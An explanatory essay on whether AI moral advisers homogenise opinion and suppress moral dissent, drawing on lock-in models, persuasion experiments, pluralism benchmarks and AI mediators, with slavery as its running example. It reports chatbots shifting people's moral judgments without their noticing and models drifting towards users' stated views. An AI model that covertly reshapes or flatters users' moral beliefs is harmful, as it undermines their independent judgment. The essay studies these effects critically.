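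Inconsistent verdicts offer a limited way round this problem. If a dilemma has one right answer, a model that gives opposite verdicts on it must be wrong once, even if nobody knows which verdict was wrong. Reversing the order of the considerations changed between 13% and 22% of verdicts, so on that assumption at least 6.5% to 11% of the models' verdicts in those comparisons were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can also be wrong both times. It could also be lower, because some of the dilemmas probably have more than one acceptable answer. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

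This method finds errors that make a judge's verdict change with order or wording. These errors are the least dangerous for moral correction, because they lead people to different sides of a question and leave somebody to argue for each. The method would miss a mistake that the judge had absorbed from nearly everyone who wrote its training text, because the judge would give the same wrong verdict in every order and wording.

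## A model of a population that consults one adviser

An AI judge that shared a moral error with nearly everyone might gradually lose it, as people kept meeting evidence against the error and developers trained later versions on what those people wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which this process can fail, even though everyone in it is honest and never stops gathering good evidence.

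The model assumes premises 3 and 5 of the dampening argument, that every user hears the same answer and moves towards it. It also assumes that the adviser learns from its users. The adviser and its users can then become locked into a false belief.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The model has N agents, one adviser and N − 1 users, who all want to estimate the same unknown number. In each round:

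1. Each user measures the number, with some random error, and averages the result with their own earlier measurements.
2. Each user combines this private estimate with the adviser's answer from the previous round to form an overall belief.
3. The adviser combines the users' overall beliefs from the previous round into a new answer, which it sends to everyone.

Each belief in the model has a degree of confidence, expressed as the number of measurements that would justify it, and more confident beliefs get more weight. L1 is the adviser's trust in each user, and L2 is each user's trust in the adviser. A listener whose trust is 1 accepts the stated confidence, while one whose trust is 0.2 treats a stated confidence of 50 measurements as 10.

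A user with ten measurements reports to the adviser, which combines them with everyone else's. The user then treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence and adds it to the same ten measurements, so the user's next report counts some of them twice. The adviser passes the inflated confidence on to everyone. Qiu and colleagues think something similar happens with chatbots, because users see them as neutral third parties and developers treat users' preferences as if chatbots had not already influenced those preferences.

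### The threshold

Let u(t) be a user's confidence after round t and a(t) the adviser's. If the adviser makes no measurements of its own, then

u(t + 1) = (t + 1) + L2 × a(t)

a(t + 1) = (N − 1) × L1 × u(t)

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

u(t + 1) = (t + 1) + (N − 1) × L1 × L2 × u(t − 1).

The term (t + 1) is the user's own evidence, which grows by one measurement each round. The rest is an echo of what users believed two rounds earlier. If (N − 1) × L1 × L2 is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, new measurements soon make no difference, and beliefs converge on a false value. If it equals 1, users still reach the truth but become overconfident on the way.

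With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. At a trust of 0.2, the product is 4, four times the threshold, even though everyone discounts what they hear by 80%. By round 20, the users have made a total of 2,000 measurements, but each user is as confident as if they had made about 930,000.

The threshold falls as the number of users grows. With a billion users, a trust of about 0.00003 in each direction would be enough for lock-in, which is hard to believe. Qiu and colleagues accept that people trust each member of a large group less, and note that a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The result also depends on the adviser becoming more confident as it gains users. If the adviser averaged users' beliefs but reported only one person's confidence, L1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the product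 would equal L2. Lock-in would then require users to give the adviser's answer more weight than its reported confidence implied.

### How wrong the final belief is

Under the theorem, a population above the threshold has no chance of converging exactly on the truth, so even a near miss counts as false. The equations also show how large the miss is likely to be, and lock-in does little harm if the early evidence is good. With 100 users and a trust of 0.2, evidence from the first two rounds makes up 75% of the final belief, and evidence from the first ten makes up more than 99.9%. The final estimate is about as accurate as the average of 300 measurements, and a user working alone would need about 300 rounds to match it.

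Lock-in does much more harm if the early evidence has a bias that later evidence lacks. Pennsylvania's lawmakers in 1688 heard about slavery mostly from people who owned slaves or traded in them, and Olaudah Equiano did not publish his account of being enslaved until 1789. In a locked-in population, all the testimony after the tenth round would together count for less than one part in a thousand.

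### Users who ignore the adviser

Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to users with different levels of trust. They multiply the adviser's trust in each user by that user's trust in the adviser, and lock-in follows if the sum of these products stays above 1. Someone who ignores the adviser adds nothing, and someone with a trust of 0.2 in each direction adds 0.04. The table applies this to 100 users, some of whom ignore the adviser. Its figures are calculated from the theorem and the model's equations.

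| Users who trust the adviser | Total | Share of their final belief that comes from the first ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 2 | 97% |
| 30 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 25 | 1 | None in the long run |

Lock-in stops only if at most 25 of the 100 users trust the adviser. Users who ignore it still learn the truth from their own accumulating measurements. They also report to the adviser, which passes their evidence on, but this evidence grows steadily while the echoes grow exponentially. So 70 independent users cannot prevent lock-in among the other 30, although they slow it and give later evidence more influence. In the naming experiments, by contrast, a committed quarter of the group could win over the rest because people heard the minority directly.

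### What the model leaves out

Users in this model never talk to each other. Conversation would prevent lock-in only if it led them to trust the adviser less, because the theorem covers any pattern of trust and extra links between users can only strengthen the echoes.

It might do so in reality, because real people exchange reasons as well as conclusions. A user can ask what the adviser's answer is based on, and may learn that it is based on what people like the user have already said.

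The modeled adviser knows only what it learns from its users, whereas a language model has been trained on the records of other societies and can apply a principle consistently, as Bentham did. Qiu and colleagues list such independent abilities, along with fact-checking, among the forces that counter lock-in. In the population model, a large stock of good evidence at the start would bring the final belief closer to the truth, but a small steady supply would not, because the echoes would outweigh it as they outweigh the users' measurements.

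In the model, the adviser also gives everyone the same answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four language models on everyday dilemmas and found their verdicts fairly stable under superficial changes in wording, but highly sensitive to whose point of view the story took. Two people who describe the same quarrel to a real adviser could therefore get different verdicts, which would weaken the echo.

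The model's most serious limitation is that it represents a moral question as a measurable quantity. Every measurement in the model is right on average, so each user would reach the truth without an adviser. But a planter who judged slavery by his sugar harvest would not have learned that it was wrong. The theorem shows how an adviser can spoil a process that already works, but it does not cover errors that people would have kept without one.

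### A model in which users talk to each other

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar feedback loop among people who also influence one another. Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start. After that, everyone repeatedly averages the beliefs of their contacts with the answer of an AI system, which retrains on the population's beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing with or without the AI, so the model cannot show that the AI suppresses dissent, but it does show how the AI changes the weight of each person's evidence in the belief they all reach.

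Suppose the population has a majority group and a minority group half its size, and people talk mostly within their own group. If everyone's evidence counted equally, the majority's would have 67% of the weight. The model's equations imply that conversation alone gives it between 67% and 80%, with a higher share when the groups mix less. An AI whose training gives the majority more than 80% of the weight always makes the final belief less accurate. Training that favours the minority can correct the imbalance, but if people rely on the AI only lightly, it helps only at moderate levels of segregation.

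The speed of retraining also matters. When the AI updates quickly, it keeps absorbing beliefs it has just influenced, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that essentially no choice of training weights improves accuracy across all the situations they consider. When it updates slowly enough, some choices do. But in this model no new evidence arrives after the start, so slow updating has no disadvantage. A real moral adviser that updated slowly would keep repeating views that its users had already found reasons to abandon.

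They also compare one global AI with separate local ones, each trained on the people who have first-hand knowledge of its topic. Replacing the local AIs with the global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, which is a reason to worry about uniformity even where nobody is suppressing a minority view. But the advantage of local AIs depends on choosing the right people to learn from. On slavery, the people with the most first-hand knowledge were the enslaved, and a local AI trained on planters would have been worse than a global one.

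### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents, each a copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from an online debating forum on four topics:

- whether public discussion had become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline would benefit future generations
- whether the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
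- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had seen the group's opinions, and then updated their own. A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9.

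One published exchange shows the double counting. An agent believed that Ginsburg's decision not to retire was selfish, and the authority repeated that opinion back in the same words. The agent then cited "the authority's confirmation" and adopted a broader criticism of her.

The instructions probably caused some of the convergence. They told agents that the authority had expertise, required opinions of fewer than ten words, and barred agents from answering that the issue was complex. Agents received no new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether they would have ignored it. The simulation shows that language models can behave like the users in the theorem, but people may be more stubborn.

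### A year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in real users by analysing 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through one website over about a year. They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely users' messages ranged across the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

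Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The clearest evidence came from the three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from users whom the older one had influenced, diversity should start falling faster at the switch. On the main measure it did so all three times, but other measures were unclear about the last switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not.

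Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped at the switches. People may have used a new version for different tasks. More importantly, the study measured which subjects people raised, and two users arguing opposite sides of abortion would mention many of the same concepts. This measure could therefore fall without anyone changing a moral view, and it might not fall even if moral views converged.

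### How far advice moves moral judgments

Experiments give better evidence for premise 5. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues set up one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue from moral rules, such as the rule against doing harm, and another to argue from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

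Each adviser moved people towards its own way of thinking by about one standard deviation of the initial scores, which is a large effect. Two weeks later, people who had talked to the rule-based adviser kept about 72% of the shift, and those who had talked to the other kept about 81%. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas again, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 274 Americans about 11 proposed new policies that were not among the dilemmas. Talking to the rule-based adviser strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, and the analysis linked this change to less willingness to vote for each policy, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. These figures cover only the effect through attachment to moral rules, so the adviser's total effect may have been larger or smaller. The consequence-based adviser had no consistent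 effect of this kind.

The policies included free choice on abortion and the torture of terrorists, which tend to appeal to different people. Lyu and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a general reluctance to change the law. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, an adviser that stressed moral rules could protect existing practices without defending them. Such an adviser could have reduced support for the abolition of slavery, which was also a proposed new law.

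The two advisers also moved the groups' views further apart. The groups' average scores for consequence-based thinking differed by 0.06 before the conversations and by 0.77 two weeks afterwards. Several advisers with different principles could thus make a population's views more varied, whereas a single adviser would move everyone in the same direction. Premise 5 therefore leads to less dissent only when combined with premise 3.

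In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the chatbot moved people's ratings towards the middle of a nine-point scale. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, average ratings of events they had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. The 26 who had also judged some events leniently raised those ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they apparently did not notice its influence.

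Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, even without persuasion. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation, but the neutral conversations are a weak check because they covered events with average ratings already near the middle. The chatbot also had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so an adviser may change what people call wrong without affecting the punishment they want.

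### Training models to follow or anticipate moral change

Developers could try to prevent lock-in by training models to expect moral views to change. *ProgressGym*, an earlier project that Qiu led, provides materials for this: 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, and 18 models, two for each century, which stand in for the people of the time. It includes three tests, in which each step represents a century:

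- **Follow** measures how closely a model keeps up with each century's values.
- **Predict** measures how close the model comes to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve** lets the model influence the simulated people as well as learn from them, and compares the result with what happened in history.

Coevolve is the closest to the lock-in model because it includes the feedback loop. The developers tried simple retraining on each century's preferences and extrapolation, which continues past trends. If approval of a practice fell from 60% to 50% over one century, continuing the trend for two more would give 30%. On the Predict test, extrapolation did better with one common method of preference training, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 for retraining. With another method, retraining did slightly better, at 31.7 against 31.3. The developers call these results exploratory.

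The simulated people are also less historical than they appear, because the developers made them by training modern Llama 3 models further on old texts. Even the thirteenth-century model had already been trained on modern writing. The developers acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

More seriously, the Predict and Coevolve tests count closeness to later values as progress. Eugenics gained support for decades before people rejected it, so a model that in 1900 predicted the values of the next few decades would have recommended it. Extrapolation also requires an existing trend. Slaveholding was spreading in Pennsylvania in 1688, and a model that projected this trend would have moved further from the Germantown protesters' position. It could have predicted abolition only after dissenters had begun to change people's minds.

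Even following people's current views is difficult, because their judgments are unstable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their method over time, while others seemed to vary at random.

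Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should align with a person's earlier judgment, their later one, an average of the two or none of these. They argue that it should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices cannot show why a judgment changed. John Woolman wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman in 1742 and refused in 1756 to write a will that left a child in slavery. A system that learned only from his choices might have averaged the two. It would have learned more from his stated reasons, since he had already said in 1742 that slaveholding was wrong.

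## AI advisers designed to present dissenting views

Researchers who have tried to build AI advisers that present several moral views instead of one have had different aims. Some want the adviser's answers to reproduce the existing spread of opinion (distributional alignment). Others want it to make the best case for a view that few people hold. Hardly anyone has pursued the more ambitious aim of generating a moral view that nobody holds yet.

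Matching public opinion and promoting moral change can be conflicting aims for an AI adviser. In 1700, an adviser that matched colonial opinion perfectly would have defended slavery nearly every time. It would have done far less for abolition than one that argued against slavery to every slaveholder, even though the second would have been a poor guide to what colonists thought.

### Reproducing the spread of opinion

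After finding that language models draw on a narrower range of values than people do, the researchers behind *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* designed a remedy called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of 60 values appears in the reasons people give on a topic.
2. Draw a few of these values at random, choosing common ones more often.
3. Tell the model to judge a dilemma and explain its verdict using those values.
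4. Repeat with a new draw until there are as many answers as human judgments.

The average difference between people's verdicts and the models' fell from 22 percentage points to 8, a 64.3% reduction. It fell from 31 points to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

However, a user who asks once sees only one draw. The researchers therefore also merged several draws into a single answer and asked 100 people to compare merged answers with ordinary ones. They rated the merged answers as more pluralistic and no less clear, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

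An adviser that gave each view as often as people hold it would preserve minority views much better than ordinary preference training, which can reduce a view that one rater in ten prefers to one answer in billions. But such an adviser would have done little for abolition. Suppose one colonist in 1,000 wanted to end slavery in 1700. The adviser would have given the abolitionist verdict once in 1,000 answers. If 100,000 colonists had each asked once and adopted the verdict they received, there would have been about 100 abolitionists afterwards, the same number as before.

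If developers then retrained the adviser on the new opinions and repeated the process, the number of abolitionists would drift up or down by chance until everyone agreed. The chance that everyone became an abolitionist would equal the abolitionists' original share, 0.1%. Any other view with the same support would have the same chance, whether correct or mistaken. So matching the spread of opinion does not by itself protect the dissent that leads to moral correction.

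Dynamic Moral Profiling might do somewhat better, because it randomly samples values rather than verdicts. The Germantown protesters started from the Golden Rule, which nearly every colonist accepted. A model that had to judge slavery by that rule might have condemned it much more often than colonists did. But the researchers measure success by closeness to human verdicts, so they would have counted this as a failure.

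Much also depends on whose opinions the adviser matches. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* how an overall match can hide large errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy, a model that reversed the two groups' opinions would still match the overall figure of 50%. An adviser that matched only the opinions of a Caribbean island's free population would hardly ever have condemned slavery.

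*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which people from different groups first label a set of examples. The user explicitly chooses what kinds of people should sit on a jury and how many seats each kind gets. The system repeatedly draws labellers to fill those seats and predicts how each would judge a new case. It then averages the verdicts within each jury, reports the median of these averages, and lets the user explore the results.

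A developer could reserve half the seats for people harmed by a practice. But the system can predict the verdicts only of people who have labelled examples, and someone compiling such a dataset in 1700 would probably not have asked enslaved people for labels.

### Covering every reasonable view

An adviser could also include every reasonable view in each answer, however few people hold it. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight models did this on 60 questions, such as whether the government should tighten gun control.

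The 1,208 American participants wrote down their own views and voted on each other's. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. Participants also rated how well each model's answer represented their view, and a viewpoint counted as covered if its group gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On average, the models covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints. The best answers from all eight models together would have covered only 69%.

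Three newer models did no better than the older o4-mini on the 15 political questions. An automated judge estimated that Grok-4 covered 35% of the viewpoints, GPT-5.1 33% and Gemini 3 Pro 19%, compared with 36% for o4-mini. These estimates are rough, since the same judge had overestimated the coverage of one of the original eight models by ten percentage points.

Models that people considered politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. This evidence is weak because the comparison included only seven models. One plausible explanation is that a bland middle position can seem neutral because it leaves out the views of everyone who disagrees with it.

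Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer views once the user revealed a belief during a conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model can therefore express many views across all its users while each user hears mainly their own. A dissenter might be encouraged by hearing mainly their own view, but would not learn which objections to prepare for.

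Developers can train models to give a range of answers, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. However, *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a debate, so they may present the same view several times in different words.

A view as rare as abolition in 1700 might not make the list. Under the benchmark's definition, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Poole-Dayan and colleagues also left out political questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and slavery would have been one of those among colonists with power. Even if they had included it, they would probably have missed a view held by one person in 1,000, because only about 60 people answered each question. The chance that at least one of 60 people holds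 such a view is about 6%.

### A mediator for groups

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, designed to find common ground among people who disagree. Group members write their opinions. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if in an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

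*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports a test with 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The revised statements, written after members sent in criticisms, gave the minority more than its share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. Dissenters could see their objections in the final statement and still lose supporters. Philadelphia's Quaker leaders offered similar recognition in 1716, when they asked Friends to avoid offending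 opponents of slavery but changed no rule.

The majority may have had better arguments. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) observes that the minority's influence held only on average, so it is uncertain in any one group, and looks for a voting rule that would guarantee it. An earlier version of the mediator tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied member, which shows how much the designers can change the balance between majority and minority. They could also change the system's goal by instructing it to highlight disagreement, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes.

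In a later system, *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents represent the participants and can propose a statement when an important position seems to be missing. All the agents then rank the proposals to select one, so an agent can propose an unpopular position, but it probably won't be selected.

A mediator of this kind also depends on somebody in the group already holding the dissenting view. If one person in 1,000 opposed slavery and people met in groups of five, about one group in 200 would include an opponent.

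### An opponent for each user

CONSIDER, a prototype that Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, based on Mill's case for hearing opponents, does not need a dissenter in the room. It supplies an AI opponent for disputes such as those over abortion and immigration, which many people avoid discussing because of the social cost. A conversation has five stages:

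1. The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct.
3. Another agent writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, firm commitments and a main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to establish whether the dispute is about facts or values.
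5. Further models analyse the conversation, including where the two sides agreed and how seriously the user took counterarguments.

The fixed profile keeps the opponent from drifting towards the user's opinion, a sensible precaution given what Mundada and colleagues found. The goal is for users to understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise tools that count a move towards the middle of a scale as success, since a person may move out of tiredness or deference.

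Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but nobody has yet measured its effects on users. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, adopt the system's description of their values as their own, or become more entrenched in their existing views.

A rare view would get more attention with CONSIDER than with the other designs, because the opponent always takes the other side. The table is based on a hypothetical group of 1,000 colonists, one of whom opposes slavery, and on the assumption that each design works perfectly.

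| Design | Colonists who hear the case against slavery |
|---|---|
| Answers that match the spread of opinion | About 1 |
| A mediator for groups of five | 5 |
| Answers that cover every listed view | 1,000 if the view is on the list, otherwise none |
| An opponent for each user | 999 if slavery is on the list of topics, otherwise none |

The approaches in the last two rows depend on a list of subjects that somebody has to write. CONSIDER's designers chose subjects that already polarise people. Slavery did not yet polarise people in Pennsylvania in 1700, so a similar tool might have added it only after dissenters had made it controversial.

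AI devil's advocates offer groups a similar kind of opposition. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a model instructed to identify the applicant a group currently favours and gently make the case for a rival in at most 75 words. The model must keep to facts about the applicants and may not suggest which qualities matter most. In a moral dispute, this restriction would make the model much less useful, because people often agree on the facts and disagree about what matters.

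An AI devil's advocate may help dissenters even if it persuades nobody. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said after working with one, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". In Granovetter's model, that feeling could lead someone to speak up if they need only a few others to do so first. But this is one person's remark, and the system had a subtle effect on the groups' decisions. Another junior member thought it was not worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

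### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, recommend "Socratic" advisers, which question users and leave the decision to them. Such advisers cannot give everyone the same verdict, because they don't give verdicts. In the paper's example, if you tell a friend that it is raining, your friend has to trust you, but if you point out of the window, your friend can see the rain.

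Landes and colleagues argue that people who only follow moral advice never learn why an act is wrong, so they cannot judge unfamiliar cases and are no better off if they lose the adviser. The same objection applies to Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor, which never prompts users to question the values they have given it. Landes and colleagues also cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks that people who leave moral thinking to others are free-riding on the rest of their community.

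This case for Socratic advisers is philosophical, and Landes and colleagues did not test one. They admit that a question can imply a moral judgement, as when an adviser asks, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" If everyone received the same questions, they would also tend to think about the same things. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test with 1,000 moral scenarios, found that models favour certain moral theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. An adviser with this bias might rarely ask about loyalty or character.

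Good questions can also help people defend a bad position. Elizabeth Anderson's account of slaveholders suggests that a planter who carefully answered a Socratic adviser's questions might have ended up with a more coherent defence of slavery.

Even so, open questions may be the best available way to reach a view that nobody holds yet, because the designer does not have to know the answer. Landes and colleagues also suggest that an AI could offer moral perspectives that no human has thought of. They point to professional Go players, who improved after seeing how AI programs played. But a Go player can test a new strategy by playing it, while most moral arguments have no similar test. Developers could ask a model which accepted practices people avoid questioning and have it write the best objection to each. Most of the objections would probably be poor or already familiar, and people would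 have to pick out the few that were good and new.

Current tests would give developers little reason to build AI advisers that dissent. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or online crowds, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. A model that reached a correct verdict before anyone else would usually have lost marks for disagreeing with the standard.

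*MOREBENCH* scores reasoning rather than conclusions. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases, the two sides received almost equal scores, 0.53 and 0.55. A good argument for an unusual view could therefore score well. However, the criteria also penalise advice to break the law, and helping a fugitive slave was illegal in the United States in 1850.

### False balance and harmful views

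An adviser that always presents another side can make a settled question look open. Someone who asks today whether slavery was wrong and receives two cases of equal length learns less than someone who gets a plain answer. A developer can avoid much of this problem by having the adviser answer first, then give the opposing case and say how much evidence and support it has.

False factual claims are harder to deal with. CONSIDER cannot look up evidence, and its instructions encourage it to explore a user's factual claims without necessarily disputing them. An adviser like this might have argued with a eugenicist about liberty without challenging his false beliefs about heredity.

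A more serious worry is that an adviser that makes the best case for rare views will sometimes help terrible ones. In 1904 it would have presented Galton's case for eugenics to people who had never considered it, though by 1930 it would have presented his critics' case to people who took eugenics for granted. Mill would say, correctly, that people who never hear a bad argument cannot learn to answer it, but a persuasive argument can also win converts before anyone has produced a good answer.

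Developers can reduce this risk by designing the adviser to include the strongest objections each time it presents a dissenting view, and to treat requests for arguments differently from requests for practical help. An adviser could have explained the case for sterilisation to a student without helping a superintendent choose which patients to sterilise. The remaining risk depends on how well parliaments, courts and public debate reject bad ideas, as it did with the eugenicists.

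### Who decides which views deserve a hearing

If an adviser presents only reasonable views, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. A test based on public support excludes dissenters when they are fewest and most need a hearing. Testing views against evidence means relying on experts, and the experts of Bentham's day misled him about masturbation. The best compromise is probably for the adviser to present a default list of views and argue for almost any other on request. Users who do not know that a view exists cannot request it, although they could ask what their own position overlooks.

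AI companies currently make most of these decisions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's aim that its Llama models should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. They may reach unconventional conclusions when reasoning about ethics, but should have a strong default of behaving conventionally. They may voice moral disagreement, even with Anthropic, and decline to take part in something they judge wrong, but they may not use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight.

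The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instruct the model to take an objective point of view by default and to give each significant view attention according to its support. They instruct it to say plainly that grave violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

These rules give good results on slavery today, but they would have worked less well in 1700. Hardly anyone in power contested slavery then, so a rule about contested questions might not have applied to it. A rule that gives views attention according to their support would have given abolition little space, because few respected sources defended abolition. Anthropic's allowance for unconventional conclusions would have been more useful to a dissenter. But a model that does not volunteer its opinions would have shared such a conclusion mainly with people who asked, and few slaveholders had a reason to ask.

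### Sincere and role-played dissent

Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that role-played dissent stimulates less thought than sincere dissent. This supports Mill's demand for opponents who believe what they say, and it counts against CONSIDER and AI devil's advocates, which take a position because they are instructed to. One likely reason for the difference is that sincere dissenters often risk something. When Benjamin Lay gave up his standing among the Quakers to oppose slavery, even people who thought him mad could see that he meant it. An AI opponent can't show sincerity in this way because it has no such standing to lose.

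Landes and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people can learn from a speaker who is not sincere. In their example, a colleague jokes that a biologist has got her statistics wrong, and the joke leads her to find a real mistake. But they also describe a version in which she laughs and checks nothing until a colleague with training in statistics raises the same point seriously. So a role-played objection can work, but people are more likely to ignore it than a sincere one.

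Many people rarely meet a sincere opponent of practices that everyone around them accepts. For them, the alternative to an AI opponent may be no opponent, so AI dissent needs to be compared with no dissent as well as with sincere dissent. The danger is that they will think they have heard the other side and stop looking for people who believe it.

An adviser could avoid some of this by directing users to real dissenters. In 1750, an adviser asked about slavery could have given the user Ralph Sandiford's tract and explained that the Quakers had disowned him for publishing it. This would work only for views that somebody had dared to publish, so it would not have helped anyone find Bentham's essay.
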